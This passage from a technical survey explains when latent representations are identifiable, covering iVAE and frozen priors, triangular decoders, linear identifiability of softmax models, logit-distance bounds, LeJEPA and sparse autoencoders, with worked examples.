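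The favourable conditions included far more labels than the six the theorem requires for these data. But the guarantee for training assumes that the approximate encoder can represent the exact distribution of the latents given an observation. The encoder produced only one variance per latent, which is generally not enough, so the good result went slightly beyond what the theory guarantees.

They also compared iVAE with time-contrastive learning, an earlier method that trains a network to recognise which segment an observation came from. iVAE was slightly better with 10 to 50 segments. It was much better when one observed variable was enough to recognise the segment, because the classifier could then succeed without separating the latents.

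The original paper stated that the theorem also covered discrete observations. After publication, Khemakhem and colleagues found an error in the proof for the discrete case and withdrew the claim, though they kept simulations in which the method appeared to work on discrete data. In later simulations by Dideriksen and colleagues, iVAE performed about as well as two other models with label-dependent priors.

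### Freezing the priors

iVAE learns the prior for each label, but as the intersection theorem suggests, fixed priors leave fewer maps. Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved that if the priors of K + 1 environments (their term for labelled groups such as the rooms) are frozen members of one exponential family, the decoder can be unique.

The proof uses the same density ratios. Let η₀, …, η_K be the frozen weights. Since a now preserves each prior, the learned weights and statistics equal the true ones, and step 3 becomes

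(ηᵢ − η₀)·T(z) = (ηᵢ − η₀)·T(a(z)).

If the K differences ηᵢ − η₀ are linearly independent, then T(a(z)) = T(z). If T is also injective, then a(z) = z. The decoder can be any injective function, and the priors of all further environments can still be learned.

The theorem assumes that the weights span the K-dimensional space, but the proof needs their differences to span it. For example, the means (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) span the plane but lie on one line. Reflecting the latents in that line leaves all three Gaussian priors unchanged, so the decoder is not unique. T must also be injective as a whole. Freezing the priors N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), for instance, determines z² but not the sign of z.

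With too few environments, part of the latent space remains ambiguous. Suppose there are three latents with variance 1 and only two environments, with means (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The first latent is determined exactly, but the model can rotate the other two by any angle, even one that depends on z₁.

### Two environments and one latent

The smallest exact case has one latent and two environments with the frozen priors N(0, 1) and N(1, 1). At the point z, the second density divided by the first is

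exp(−(z − 1)²/2) / exp(−z²/2) = exp(z − 1/2).

An indeterminacy map a preserves both priors, so it preserves this ratio. Therefore exp(a(z) − 1/2) = exp(z − 1/2), and a(z) = z.

With only the first environment there is no ratio to preserve, and the reflection z → −z survives. The second environment rules it out, because it would turn N(1, 1) into N(−1, 1). If the model learns the means, however, it can compensate. With learned means μ₀ and μ₁ and variance 1, the ratios match if

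z − 1/2 = (μ₁ − μ₀)·a(z) − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/2,

so a is affine, and the fixed variance leaves only a(z) = z + p and a(z) = −z + p. The table lists the continuous maps that survive when the true priors are N(0, 1) and N(1, 1).

| What the modeller fixes | Surviving maps |
|---|---|
| Both priors | z |
| The first prior, and the variance of the second | z and −z |
| Only the two variances, at 1 | z + p and −z + p, for every p |
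| Only that the two variances are equal | All affine maps |

The data limit which frozen priors can fit. With enough data, we can estimate how much more likely an observation is in the second environment than in the first, and this ratio doesn't depend on how a model encodes the observation. Under the frozen priors N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 1 in each environment. If the true priors are N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the standard deviation is 2, and no decoder can make the frozen model fit. The data therefore determine how far apart the two priors are, but not where zero lies or which direction is positive.

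This also means that freezing a prior is not the only way to get a unique decoder. Suppose the true priors are N(1, 1) and N(2, 1), and the model uses N(m, 1) and N(2m, 1) with a learned positive m. The distance between the model's priors is m, which the data determine, so m = 1 and only the identity remains. This is a counterexample to the conclusion Xi and Bloem-Reddy reached in 2021, in *Multiple Environments Can Reduce Indeterminacy in VAEs*, that a unique decoder is impossible if no environment has a fixed prior. In their 2023 paper, they allow that there may be no map except the identity that carries allowed priors to allowed priors, but they think this would be difficult to arrange in a general and flexible way.

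### Triangular decoders

A unique decoder is also possible without labels if the decoder has a particular form. In a triangular monotone decoder, the first observed variable depends only on the first latent, the second on the first two, and so on:

x₁ = g₁(z₁), x₂ = g₂(z₁, z₂), …

Each component of a triangular decoder increases with its last argument. Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved that only one such decoder fits a given data distribution if the prior is fixed and has a positive density everywhere, and if there are as many latents as observed variables. The prior can be a standard Gaussian, under which factor analysis cannot determine the rotation of the latents.

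The reason is that only one map of this form can carry a given prior to a given distribution of observations. It is called the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, and for two variables its construction has two steps:

1. On a line, exactly one increasing map carries one distribution to another. It matches ranks, so the value with 30 per cent of the first distribution below it goes to the value with 30 per cent of the second below it. This determines g₁.
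2. For each value of z₁, g₂ must carry the distribution of z₂ given z₁ to the distribution of x₂ given x₁. It increases with z₂, so it must match ranks too.

Neither step leaves any freedom. The true and learned decoders both map the same prior to the same distribution, so they are equal.

If the model learns the prior but requires independent latents, the indeterminacy map a is the Knothe–Rosenblatt map between two distributions with independent coordinates. Because the distribution of z₂ is the same for every z₁, the map applied to z₂ does not depend on z₁, and a transforms each coordinate separately. Triangular decoders therefore identify independent latents up to increasing componentwise maps, without permutations, even when the latents are Gaussian.

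The theorem relies on two properties of triangular maps. Composing or inverting them gives another triangular map, and the only one that maps a distribution to itself is the identity. Optimal transport maps, which move one distribution to another at the lowest total transport cost, have the second property because leaving every point in place has zero transport cost. In general they lack the first, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy know of no flexible class of decoders for which optimal transport gives the same guarantee.

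An image has many more pixels than latents, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest pairing such data with a second view of the same latents. For example, a study might have a few clinical measurements and a large set of genetic data for each patient. If a triangular decoder for the clinical measurements determines the latents exactly, the decoder for the genetic data is also determined, because the same indeterminacy map must apply to both decoders.

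### Reversing the order of the variables

The triangular form depends on the order of the observed variables. In the exam example from factor analysis, the two scores, measured from their averages, have the covariance matrix [[4, 2], [2, 2]]. With a standard Gaussian prior, every rotation of the loadings fits.

If x₁ comes first, its variance of 4 gives x₁ = 2z₁. Given x₁, the second score x₂ has mean x₁/2 = z₁ and variance 2 − 2²/4 = 1, so x₂ = z₁ + z₂. The decoder is [[2, 0], [1, 1]].

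If we start with x₂, which has variance 2, then x₂ = √2·z̃₁. Given x₂, x₁ has mean x₂ and variance 4 − 2²/2 = 2, so x₁ = √2·z̃₁ + √2·z̃₂. Swapping the two latents gives the other loading matrix of the exam example, [[√2, √2], [0, √2]].

| Student's scores (x₁, x₂) | Latents when x₁ comes first | Latents when x₂ comes first |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
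| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The third student is above average in one ability and average in the other according to the first analysis, but equally far above average in both according to the second. Each analyst can prove that no other decoder of the form they chose fits.

The Darmois construction is the Knothe–Rosenblatt encoder for a uniform prior, so the order of the variables matters in the same way for the teacher's records of a total and a second mark. If a modeller fixes a uniform prior and puts the total first, the decoder is unique and fits the data perfectly, but the recovered latents are wrong.

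A good fit is not evidence for the chosen order. A triangular monotone map exists between any two distributions with positive densities, so every order and every such prior fits the data perfectly. Frozen priors for several environments are easier to test, because the distances between those priors can be inconsistent with the data.

### What a unique decoder establishes

A unique decoder is evidence about the true latents only to the extent that there are independent reasons to believe the model's assumptions.

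Suppose the true latent is an object's size, and the logarithm of the size follows N(0, 1) in one room and N(1, 1) in the other. If a modeller freezes these two Gaussians as the priors, only one decoder fits, and its latent is the logarithm of the size. With the corresponding log-normal priors, again only one decoder fits, but its latent is the size itself. The two models fit equally well. Any bijection h of the latent space gives another model that fits just as well, because applying h to all the frozen priors and h⁻¹ before the decoder leaves the distribution of the photographs unchanged. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, each model is statistically identifiable up to the identity, but at most one is structurally identifiable in this sense.

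The frozen environments work like the fixed points of a thermometer. Assigning 0 to the freezing point of water and 100 to its boiling point gives every laboratory the same scale, but it doesn't make 0 a special temperature. Assuming Gaussian priors also determines the spacing of the values in between.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy accept this limitation and doubt that recovering the truth is the right standard. They argue that this standard assumes the latents are objectively real and the model contains the true process, and that the data cannot confirm either assumption. They would judge a model by whether it serves its purpose. Two research groups that fit the same model to the same unlimited data should reach the same conclusion, and a unique decoder guarantees this for anything they calculate from the latents. Fixing the prior is also a minor restriction, since ordinary variational autoencoders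 already do it.

However, guessing suitable priors for several environments is difficult because a wrong guess can make a perfect fit impossible. Xi and Bloem-Reddy allow a model to learn its priors first, as iVAE does, as long as the modeller freezes them at some point during training. They recommend publishing the frozen parameters with the results.

In the two-environment example, suppose one laboratory learns the means 0 and 1 and another learns 5 and 4. Their latents are then related by z̃ = 5 − z, and neither laboratory has made a mistake. If the first publishes its means, the second can freeze the same ones and will obtain the same latents. The published environments can also anchor later data, because new environments can have learned priors without changing the code of any earlier observation. But the means 0 and 1 are an arbitrary result of one training run, and publishing them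 makes them a shared convention. Xi and Bloem-Reddy say that how to choose the frozen priors is still an open question, and that the answer depends on what the model is for.

Sometimes the modeller has better grounds for the choice. If a machine places the objects, and its settings determine the distribution of positions in each room, the frozen priors describe how the data arose, and only the true decoder fits under them. The modeller can have similar grounds for the order in a triangular decoder. If students sit the first exam before the second, the second result cannot influence the first. This is a reason to put x₁ first, but not a sufficient one, because an ability that in the model affects only the second exam may have affected both.

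## Encoders trained by prediction

Nearly all the models discussed so far have a decoder that turns latents into observations. Many commonly used encoders have no decoder. An image classifier computes a vector, or code, from a photograph and uses it only to predict a label. A language model computes a code from a text and uses it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Joint-embedding models predict the code of one observation from the code of a related one, such as a neighboring frame of the same video.

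An encoder trained by prediction can discard anything that doesn't help the prediction, so it need not be injective on the data manifold. There is also no learned decoder to compare with the true one. The theory therefore compares the codes of two trained models, and relating those codes to the true latents requires extra assumptions about the data.

### Equal predictions and linear maps

Classifiers and language models usually end with the same formula. The encoder f turns the input x into a code f(x) with d entries, and the model has one vector w_y for each possible output y. The softmax function turns the dot products into probabilities:

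p(y | x) = exp(w_y·f(x)) / Σ exp(w_y′·f(x)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models with the same d give the same probabilities for every input, an invertible matrix A turns one encoder into the other, provided that the outputs are varied enough. The proof is short:

1. Pick a reference output 0. Dividing p(y | x) by p(0 | x) cancels the sum, so log(p(y | x)/p(0 | x)) = (w_y − w₀)·f(x).
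2. The second model, with encoder f̃ and vectors w̃_y, gives the same probabilities. Therefore (w_y − w₀)·f(x) = (w̃_y − w̃₀)·f̃(x).
3. Take d further outputs and put the differences w_y − w₀ into the columns of a matrix L, and the differences w̃_y − w̃₀ into L̃. The d equations together read Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x).
4. If L and L̃ are invertible, f̃(x) = (L̃ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), and the matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every input.

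Suppose a model with d = 2 gives a photograph the probabilities 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for car. The log-ratios of cat and dog to car are log 6 = 1.79 and log 3 = 1.10. If the vectors for cat, dog and car are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the code must be (1.79, 1.10). If they are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the code must be (0.69, 1.10). For every photograph, if the first code is (f₁, f₂), the second is (f₁ − f₂, f₂).

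The condition on L, which Roeder and colleagues call diversity, requires at least d + 1 outputs whose vectors do not all lie in one hyperplane. The smallest GPT-2 language model has codes with 768 entries and about 50,000 tokens, so it has more than enough outputs. A classifier with ten classes and codes with 512 entries has too few.

### Why the true latents are missing

The proof does not depend on how the inputs arose. Step 4 shows that the code is the list of log-ratios written in other coordinates, so two photographs with the same predicted probabilities have the same code, even if one shows a cat on a beach and the other a cat in a forest. The theorem establishes what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. It gives no reason to expect the entries of the code to include the cat's position or size.

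If the true latents z = g⁻¹(x) determine the outputs in the same way, then p(y | x) is proportional to exp(v_y·z) for some vectors v_y. The true encoder g⁻¹ is then the encoder of a softmax model, so the theorem gives f(x) = Az. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* also recovers the true latents up to an affine map. Roeder and colleagues explain that it does so by assuming an invertible decoder and a probabilistic model of the latents, neither of which their theorem needs.

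Even agreement between two models depends on both fitting the true probabilities exactly. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is impossible for real text, because softmax gives every token a positive probability, but some sequences never occur.

Roeder and colleagues therefore measured how close the codes of separately trained models come to being linearly related. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated linear combinations of two sets of codes. The mean of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the codes. In a model that matches the top half of an image with its bottom half, the mean correlation between training runs rose with the amount of data and the width of the network. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, after reducing the codes to their leading principal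 components. The codes of the last layer, the one the theorem covers, were much more similar across models than those of three earlier layers.

### Codes of different sizes

The theorem applies only to two models with the same d, so strictly it does not cover the comparison between different sizes of GPT-2. Marconato and colleagues removed both this restriction and the diversity condition.

A model with codes (f₁, f₂) makes the same predictions as a model with codes (f₁, f₂, s), where s is any function of the input, if the second model uses the same output vectors with a zero appended to each. The zeros keep the dot products the same. In general, the predictions depend only on the part of the codes that contributes to the dot products with the differences w_y − w₀. Marconato and colleagues call the dimension of this part the effective complexity of the model, which is 2 for both models here.

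They proved that two models of any sizes give the same predictions if and only if they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps relate the contributing parts of their codes and of their output vectors. Together, these maps must preserve the dot products between codes and output vectors.

This determines which linear patterns equivalent models share. Suppose a linear function of a text's code predicts whether the model would answer "yes" if asked "Is the text written in English?" after the text. If this function uses only the contributing part of the code, every model with the same predictions has a similar function. If it uses s, some of those models may not have one. Similarly, if differences between output vectors are parallel in one model, such as "easy" minus "easiest" and "lucky" minus "luckiest", their contributing parts are parallel in every equivalent model, but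 the full differences may not be.

### Errors between pretrained models

Nelson and colleagues compared the codes of pairs of independently trained models with the same loss and training data. For each pair, they found the best map within some family from one set of codes to the other, then averaged the remaining distance between matching codes. They divided this average by the diameter of the latent space, the distance between its two most distant codes. An error of 0.131 means that matching codes are on average 13.1 per cent of the diameter apart after mapping.

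| Pair of models | Permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Pythia-160M) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| Image classifiers (ResNet-18) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The permutation may flip signs, and the rigid map includes one overall scale factor. Fitting these two maps and the linear one uses information about which codes belong to the same input, while ICA finds its axes without that information.

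Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, but the figures support a more cautious reading. If the two Pythia models made identical predictions, the linear error would be zero. The linear map also improves little on the rigid one, and it could hardly have done worse, because the linear family contains the rigid maps. The errors are computed on the models' training data, which favours a linear map with 768² ≈ 590,000 adjustable coefficients. Because the diameter depends on only two codes, a few outliers can make all the errors in a row look small, so comparisons within a row are safer.

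The theorem for nearly isometric decoders predicts that the masked autoencoders' codes agree up to a rigid map, with some error. Using a general linear map instead cuts that error by more than half, so the codes seem to differ by stretches as well as rotations. ICA achieved 25 per cent (Pythia) to 59 per cent (the first pair of autoencoders) of the improvement that the best rigid map makes over a permutation, so the individual axes of the two language models agree only loosely.

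### Close predictions from different codes

Independently trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so the linear theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly linear maps. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that they do not, at least when closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input x, the KL divergence is the average of log(p(y | x)/p̃(y | x)) over the outputs y, weighted by p(y | x). Minimising cross-entropy, the usual training loss, also minimises the KL divergence from the true probabilities.

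A small version of their construction has four labels and two-dimensional codes. In the first model, the output vectors of A, B, C and D have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. Each image's code is the unit vector in the direction of its label's output vector. The second model is the same except that the directions for B and C are swapped. No linear map takes the first model's codes to the second's, because images labeled A and C have opposite codes in the first model and perpendicular codes in the second.

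Both models give the correct label the same probability, 99.5 per cent for ρ = 6, and differ only on the wrong labels. For an image of A, the first model gives B a probability of 0.25 per cent and C a probability of 0.0006 per cent, and the second model swaps these two figures. The KL divergence gives such differences very little weight, and the divergence tends to zero as ρ grows. The proof of the linear theorem, however, uses the log-ratios of unlikely outputs just as much as those of likely ones.

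| Length ρ | KL divergence | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 0.00007 | 17.0 |

The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of codes is 0.5 throughout. Nielsen and colleagues chose an arrangement in which this correlation is at most 0.001, while the KL divergence falls from 0.8866 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. They also showed that if every training input has a single label, two models can both come as close as desired to zero loss even though no linear map relates their codes.

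Two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, learned different codes despite nearly equal test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. Each code had two entries, which is very few for ten classes. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one code, and between the automobiles and the horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation between the codes was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, which is not small, so their predictions differed noticeably despite the similar losses. In a synthetic task, wider networks gave more similar codes.

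### A distance that controls the codes

The last column of the table points to a better measure. The logits of a model are the dot products w_y·f(x), after shifting the output vectors so that their mean is zero. The logit distance D is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' lists of logits. Let W be the matrix with one shifted output vector per row, so that the logits are u(x) = W·f(x), and let W⁺ be its pseudoinverse. If the columns of W are linearly independent, f(x) = W⁺u(x), and therefore

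f(x) − W⁺W̃·f̃(x) = W⁺(u(x) − ũ(x)).

The matrix W⁺W̃ maps the second model's codes linearly to the first's. Its root-mean-square error is at most D/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of W. In the four-label example, D and σ both equal √2·ρ, so the bound is 1, the length of the codes. The bound is therefore uninformative in this example, as it should be.

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved that the mean canonical correlation is at least 1 − D²/(dμ), where D is the logit distance, d is the number of entries in a code, and μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the logits. Their 2025 paper used a more complicated distance, built from log-probabilities rescaled by their spread. If that distance is ε, the dissimilarity of the codes is at most 2dε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. For codes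 with 768 entries, this bound is useful only if ε is below 0.00065.

The KL divergence does bound the logit distance if every output has a probability of at least τ in both models. The bound is

D² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ)·KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000 and the factor is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ cannot be improved much.

This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. On photographs from 100 classes, students that minimised the KL divergence reached an accuracy of 48.0 per cent and a mean canonical correlation of 0.515 with the teacher's codes. Students that minimised the squared logit distance reached 49.3 per cent and 0.763. On images of birds, a linear classifier was used to predict one of 33 attribute values, such as the colour of the crest, from the student's code. It did barely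 better than chance for the KL students. For students trained on absolute logit differences, it came within 17 percentage points of the teacher, although these students were less accurate at naming the class of bird. The codes in these experiments had at most 50 entries, so it is unclear how much the choice of loss matters for large language models.

### Joint-embedding models with Gaussian latents

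A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder to give similar codes to related observations, such as two nearby video frames. An encoder that gives every observation the same code would do this perfectly, so the loss needs a second term. In LeJEPA, this term pushes the distribution of the codes towards a standard Gaussian.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that this recovers the true latents up to an orthogonal map under strong assumptions. The N latents are independent standard Gaussians, and those of the second observation are

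z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. An unknown decoder g produces both observations, and the encoder has N outputs. Here the true latents appear in the theorem because the assumptions describe how the data arose.

The indeterminacy map a(z) is the code of the observation g(z). It does not have to be continuous or even a bijection. If the codes are exactly standard Gaussian, the average squared distance between a(z) and a(z′) is 2N minus twice the sum of the correlations between a_i(z) and a_i(z′). Minimising this distance therefore means making each output as predictable as possible from one observation to the next.

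1. A linear function such as z₁ has correlation ρ with its next value.
2. For a quadratic function such as z₁² − 1, the expected next value is ρ²z₁² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z₁² − 1), so the correlation is ρ².
3. In general, any function of Gaussian latents with finite variance is a sum of uncorrelated parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, plus a constant. These parts are combinations of Hermite polynomials, and the part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ.
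4. If w_k is the share of an output's variance in degree k, its correlation is w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …. This is at most ρ, with equality only if w₁ = 1.

The smallest possible distance is therefore 2(1 − ρ)N, and only linear maps reach it. A linear map that preserves the standard Gaussian distribution is orthogonal.

The argument rules out the maps that independence alone allows. For example, the discontinuous map from the piecewise-affine case flips the sign of z only when |z| < 1. Of its variance, 36 per cent is linear and the rest has degree 3 or higher, so for ρ = 0.9 the correlation is at most 0.79 and the distance is at least 0.42, compared with 0.2 for a linear map.

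Unlike the softmax theorem, this one tolerates small errors. Each unit of variance in the nonlinear parts adds at least 2ρ(1 − ρ) to the loss. If the loss exceeds its optimum by δ and the covariance matrix of the codes differs from the identity by ε, then some orthogonal map recovers the latents with a mean squared error of at most E + (ε + E)², where E = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For δ = 0.01 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.06 if ρ = 0.9 and 0.76 if ρ = 0.99. The bound is weak for highly similar pairs because a quadratic function of the latents is then almost as predictable as a linear one.

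### Why the latents have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse for independent latents that each evolve by some function of their current value plus independent noise, with the same distribution at both times. If the codes only have to be uncorrelated with variance 1, and every optimal encoder is linear in the latents, then the latents are Gaussian.

The reason is easiest to see for small time steps. For one latent with density p, the most predictable function φ satisfies

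φ″ + (log p)′·φ′ = −cφ

for some constant c > 0. If φ is linear, φ″ is zero and φ′ is constant, so (log p)′ is a linear function of z and log p is quadratic. Only the Gaussian has such a density. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a latent is still increasing, so it keeps the order of the values but distorts their spacing. In linear independent component analysis the Gaussian is the distribution that prevents recovery, and here it is the only one that allows it. The two results have different targets, since the Gaussian also leaves the rotation undetermined here.

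All the latents also share one value of ρ. If they instead had correlations ρ₁ = 0.9 and ρ₂ = 0.5, the function z₁² − 1 would have correlation 0.81 and be more predictable than z₂. An encoder whose codes only have to be uncorrelated would then encode z₁ and z₁² − 1 and drop z₂.

### Experiments with LeJEPA

In simulations, an invertible network mixed the latents, and an encoder of matching design was trained on the pairs. A linear map from the codes then explained over 99.9 per cent of the variance of the true latents for up to 2,048 latents. With 4,096, the share fell to 66 per cent, but a larger training batch restored it to 99.9 per cent. When the encoder was trained with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that pushes the codes of unrelated observations apart, the share was only 57 to 73 per cent from 64 latents upwards, no better than with a linear map from the raw observations. Klindt and colleagues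 attribute this to a fixed setting of the loss. Among the shapes of latent distribution they tested, recovery was best for the Gaussian.

A simulated robot arm with two joints gave a harder test, with images as observations. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process of the theorem, the codes explained up to 95 per cent of the angles' variance. With trajectories from a trained control policy, they never explained more than 50 per cent. Those trajectories break several of the theorem's assumptions. The angles are not Gaussian, and one joint moves more slowly than the other. Over a gap of four frames, the correlation between a joint's earlier and later angles was 0.997 for the slow joint and 0.991 for the fast one. Since 0.997² is 0.994, a quadratic function of the slow joint's angle may have been more predictable than the fast joint's angle, which would help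 explain the poor recovery at short gaps.

The true latents of natural photographs are unknown. Klindt and colleagues tested whether linear classifiers could read annotated factors from the codes. Mean accuracy was 67.7 per cent for LeJEPA and 58.9 per cent for DINO, an established method trained on the same images. This shows that the codes are useful, but it does not test the theorem.

### Two proposals for removing the rotation

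The remaining orthogonal map is harmless in some uses, including certain kinds of planning, but it can mix all the latents together. No criterion based on the distribution of the codes can detect it, because rotated codes have the same joint distribution over both observations. Two papers from October 2026 look for information beyond that distribution.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) takes a trained encoder and searches for the rotation that gives the fewest dependencies between latents and observed variables. The footprint of a latent is the set of observed variables that it affects for at least some latent values, and each variable in a footprint counts as one dependency. Suppose that z₁ affects x₁ and x₂, while z₂ affects x₂ and x₃, which makes four dependencies. After a rotation by 45°, both latents affect all three variables, which makes six. DSReg has to estimate how each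 observed variable changes with the codes, but it does not train a decoder.

Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers the latents up to signed permutations under two conditions. The first, that no two latents have the same footprint, is hard to satisfy with raw pixels. If a cup and a knife can each be anywhere in the picture, each object's position can affect every pixel, so all the footprints are equal.

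The other condition is that, for each observed variable, no fixed linear equation relates its derivatives with respect to the latents that affect it. A linear decoder violates this whenever an observed variable depends on two or more latents, because the decoder's derivatives are constants. In the exam example, the two latents have different footprints in each of the loading matrices [[2, 0], [1, 1]] and [[√2, √2], [0, √2]]. Both matrices have three non-zero entries, however, so counting dependencies cannot distinguish them.

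*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of observations that share some latents, z_H, and differ in the others, z_L. For example, two images may show the same arrangement of objects under different lighting and from different cameras. The method trains the first block of the code to be the same for both images. After LeJEPA has reduced the ambiguity to an orthogonal matrix Q, this block is A₁₁z_H + A₁₂z_L, where A₁₁ and A₁₂ are blocks of Q. For it to be the same for both images, A₁₂ must map every change in z_L to zero. If these changes span all directions of z_L, then A₁₂ = 0. Because Q is orthogonal, the opposite block is then zero too, so the second block of the code depends only on z_L.

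The changes in any single pair need not cover all directions. But if the lighting always changed in a fixed proportion to the camera angle, some combination of the two would stay constant and look the same in the data as a shared latent. Hua and colleagues also prove that if the first block agrees only approximately, with a mean squared difference of at most ε, the size of A₁₂ is at most √(ε/μ). Here μ measures the variation in the direction of z_L that changes least.

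SplitJEPA leaves a separate rotation or reflection undetermined within each block. With ten latents in two blocks of five, the number of free angles falls from 45 to 20. SplitJEPA requires the block sizes in advance. Both proposals build on the LeJEPA theorem, so they also assume Gaussian latents.

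## Sparse autoencoders

Two language models that make the same predictions can have activation vectors that differ by an invertible linear map, so a single entry of an activation vector has no guaranteed meaning. Within one trained model, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help find more meaningful directions by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

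### A few atoms from a large dictionary

Let x be an activation with N entries. The dictionary is a matrix D with K columns, called atoms, each of length 1, where K is much larger than N. The most common version computes

z = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b.

Training learns the matrix W and the vector b by minimising the squared distance between x and x̂. TopK keeps the k largest entries, which are normally non-negative, and sets the rest to zero. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses N = 768, K = 4,096 and k = 40 for Pythia-160M, a small language model, so each activation becomes a weighted sum of 40 atoms. An older version replaces TopK with max(0, t) and adds a penalty on the sum of the latents.

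Researchers label each latent by reading the texts that activate it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the hope that a full list of a model's features would let people check safety properties, for instance that the model never lies. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want every training run to find the same features because otherwise researchers have to redo the labelling after each run, and other groups can't replicate an explanation built on particular latents.

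As in independent component analysis, the order, scale and sign of the latents are arbitrary, so differences between runs in these respects don't matter. Atoms of length 1 fix the scale, and non-negative codes fix the sign. The target family is therefore signed permutations if only the scale is fixed, permutations with positive scaling if only the sign is fixed, and plain permutations if both are. Sparsity excludes the other linear maps. For example, rotating two latents by 45° turns the code (1, 0), with one active latent, into (0.71, 0.71), with two.

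### One point with several codes

When there are more latents than input dimensions, the decoder can be one-to-one only on sparse codes, under Squires and Ravikumar's condition on linear decoders. The condition can be stated using the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Codes with at most k active latents are unique exactly when the spark exceeds 2k. If two different codes with at most k active latents give the same activation, their difference involves at most 2k atoms and decodes to zero, so those atoms are dependent. Conversely, a dependency among at most 2k atoms can be split into two parts of at most k atoms each, which give two different codes for the same activation.

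Take three atoms in the plane: e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and d = (e₁ + e₂)/√2. Any two are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active latent are unique, and codes with two are not. The point (2, 1) has these codes:

| Active atoms | Code | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| e₁, e₂ | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
| e₁, d | (1, 0, √2) | 2.41 |
| e₂, d (only if codes can be negative) | (0, −1, 2√2) | 3.83 |

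All of these codes reconstruct the point perfectly, so knowing the dictionary isn't enough to determine the code. A penalty on the sum of the latents would favour the code with e₁ and d, but that isn't evidence that e₁ and d produced the point.

The spark condition is easy to satisfy in high dimensions. Any 768 atoms drawn at random in 768 dimensions are independent with probability one, so the codes are unique for k up to 384. Song and colleagues use a theorem that extends uniqueness to the dictionary itself. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce a sufficiently rich set of activations exactly with k active latents, they agree up to permutation and scaling. The theorem's set has k·C(K, k)² activations, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from K. For K = 4,096 and k = 40, that is about 10¹⁹⁴. A smaller set might be enough, but the theorem doesn't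 cover that case or allow any reconstruction error.

### A definition for trained autoencoders

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello allow for errors. They take two autoencoders of the same design, trained separately on unlimited data from the same distribution, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The model is nearly identifiable if there is a signed permutation matrix Π such that

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D.

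The same Π has to match both the codes and the atoms. This is a form of statistical identifiability and is informative only when ε_z and ε_D are small.

The definition has a separate condition for codes because matching dictionaries don't guarantee matching codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder with at most k active latents has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms. For k = 2, they use e₁, e₂ and two slanted atoms such as (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The point (3, 3) equals both 3e₁ + 3e₂ and √5 times the sum of the slanted atoms. Every point of the plane has a code on each pair, so one can rewrite any encoder's reconstructions using a different pair.

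The theorem shows that bad dictionaries exist, which is weaker than the conclusion that SAEs are highly unstable. In the construction, all atoms lie in a subspace of dimension k, where k atoms are enough to describe everything, and nothing suggests that trained dictionaries look like this. A TopK network may also be unable to compute the rival encoder.

### The restricted isometry property

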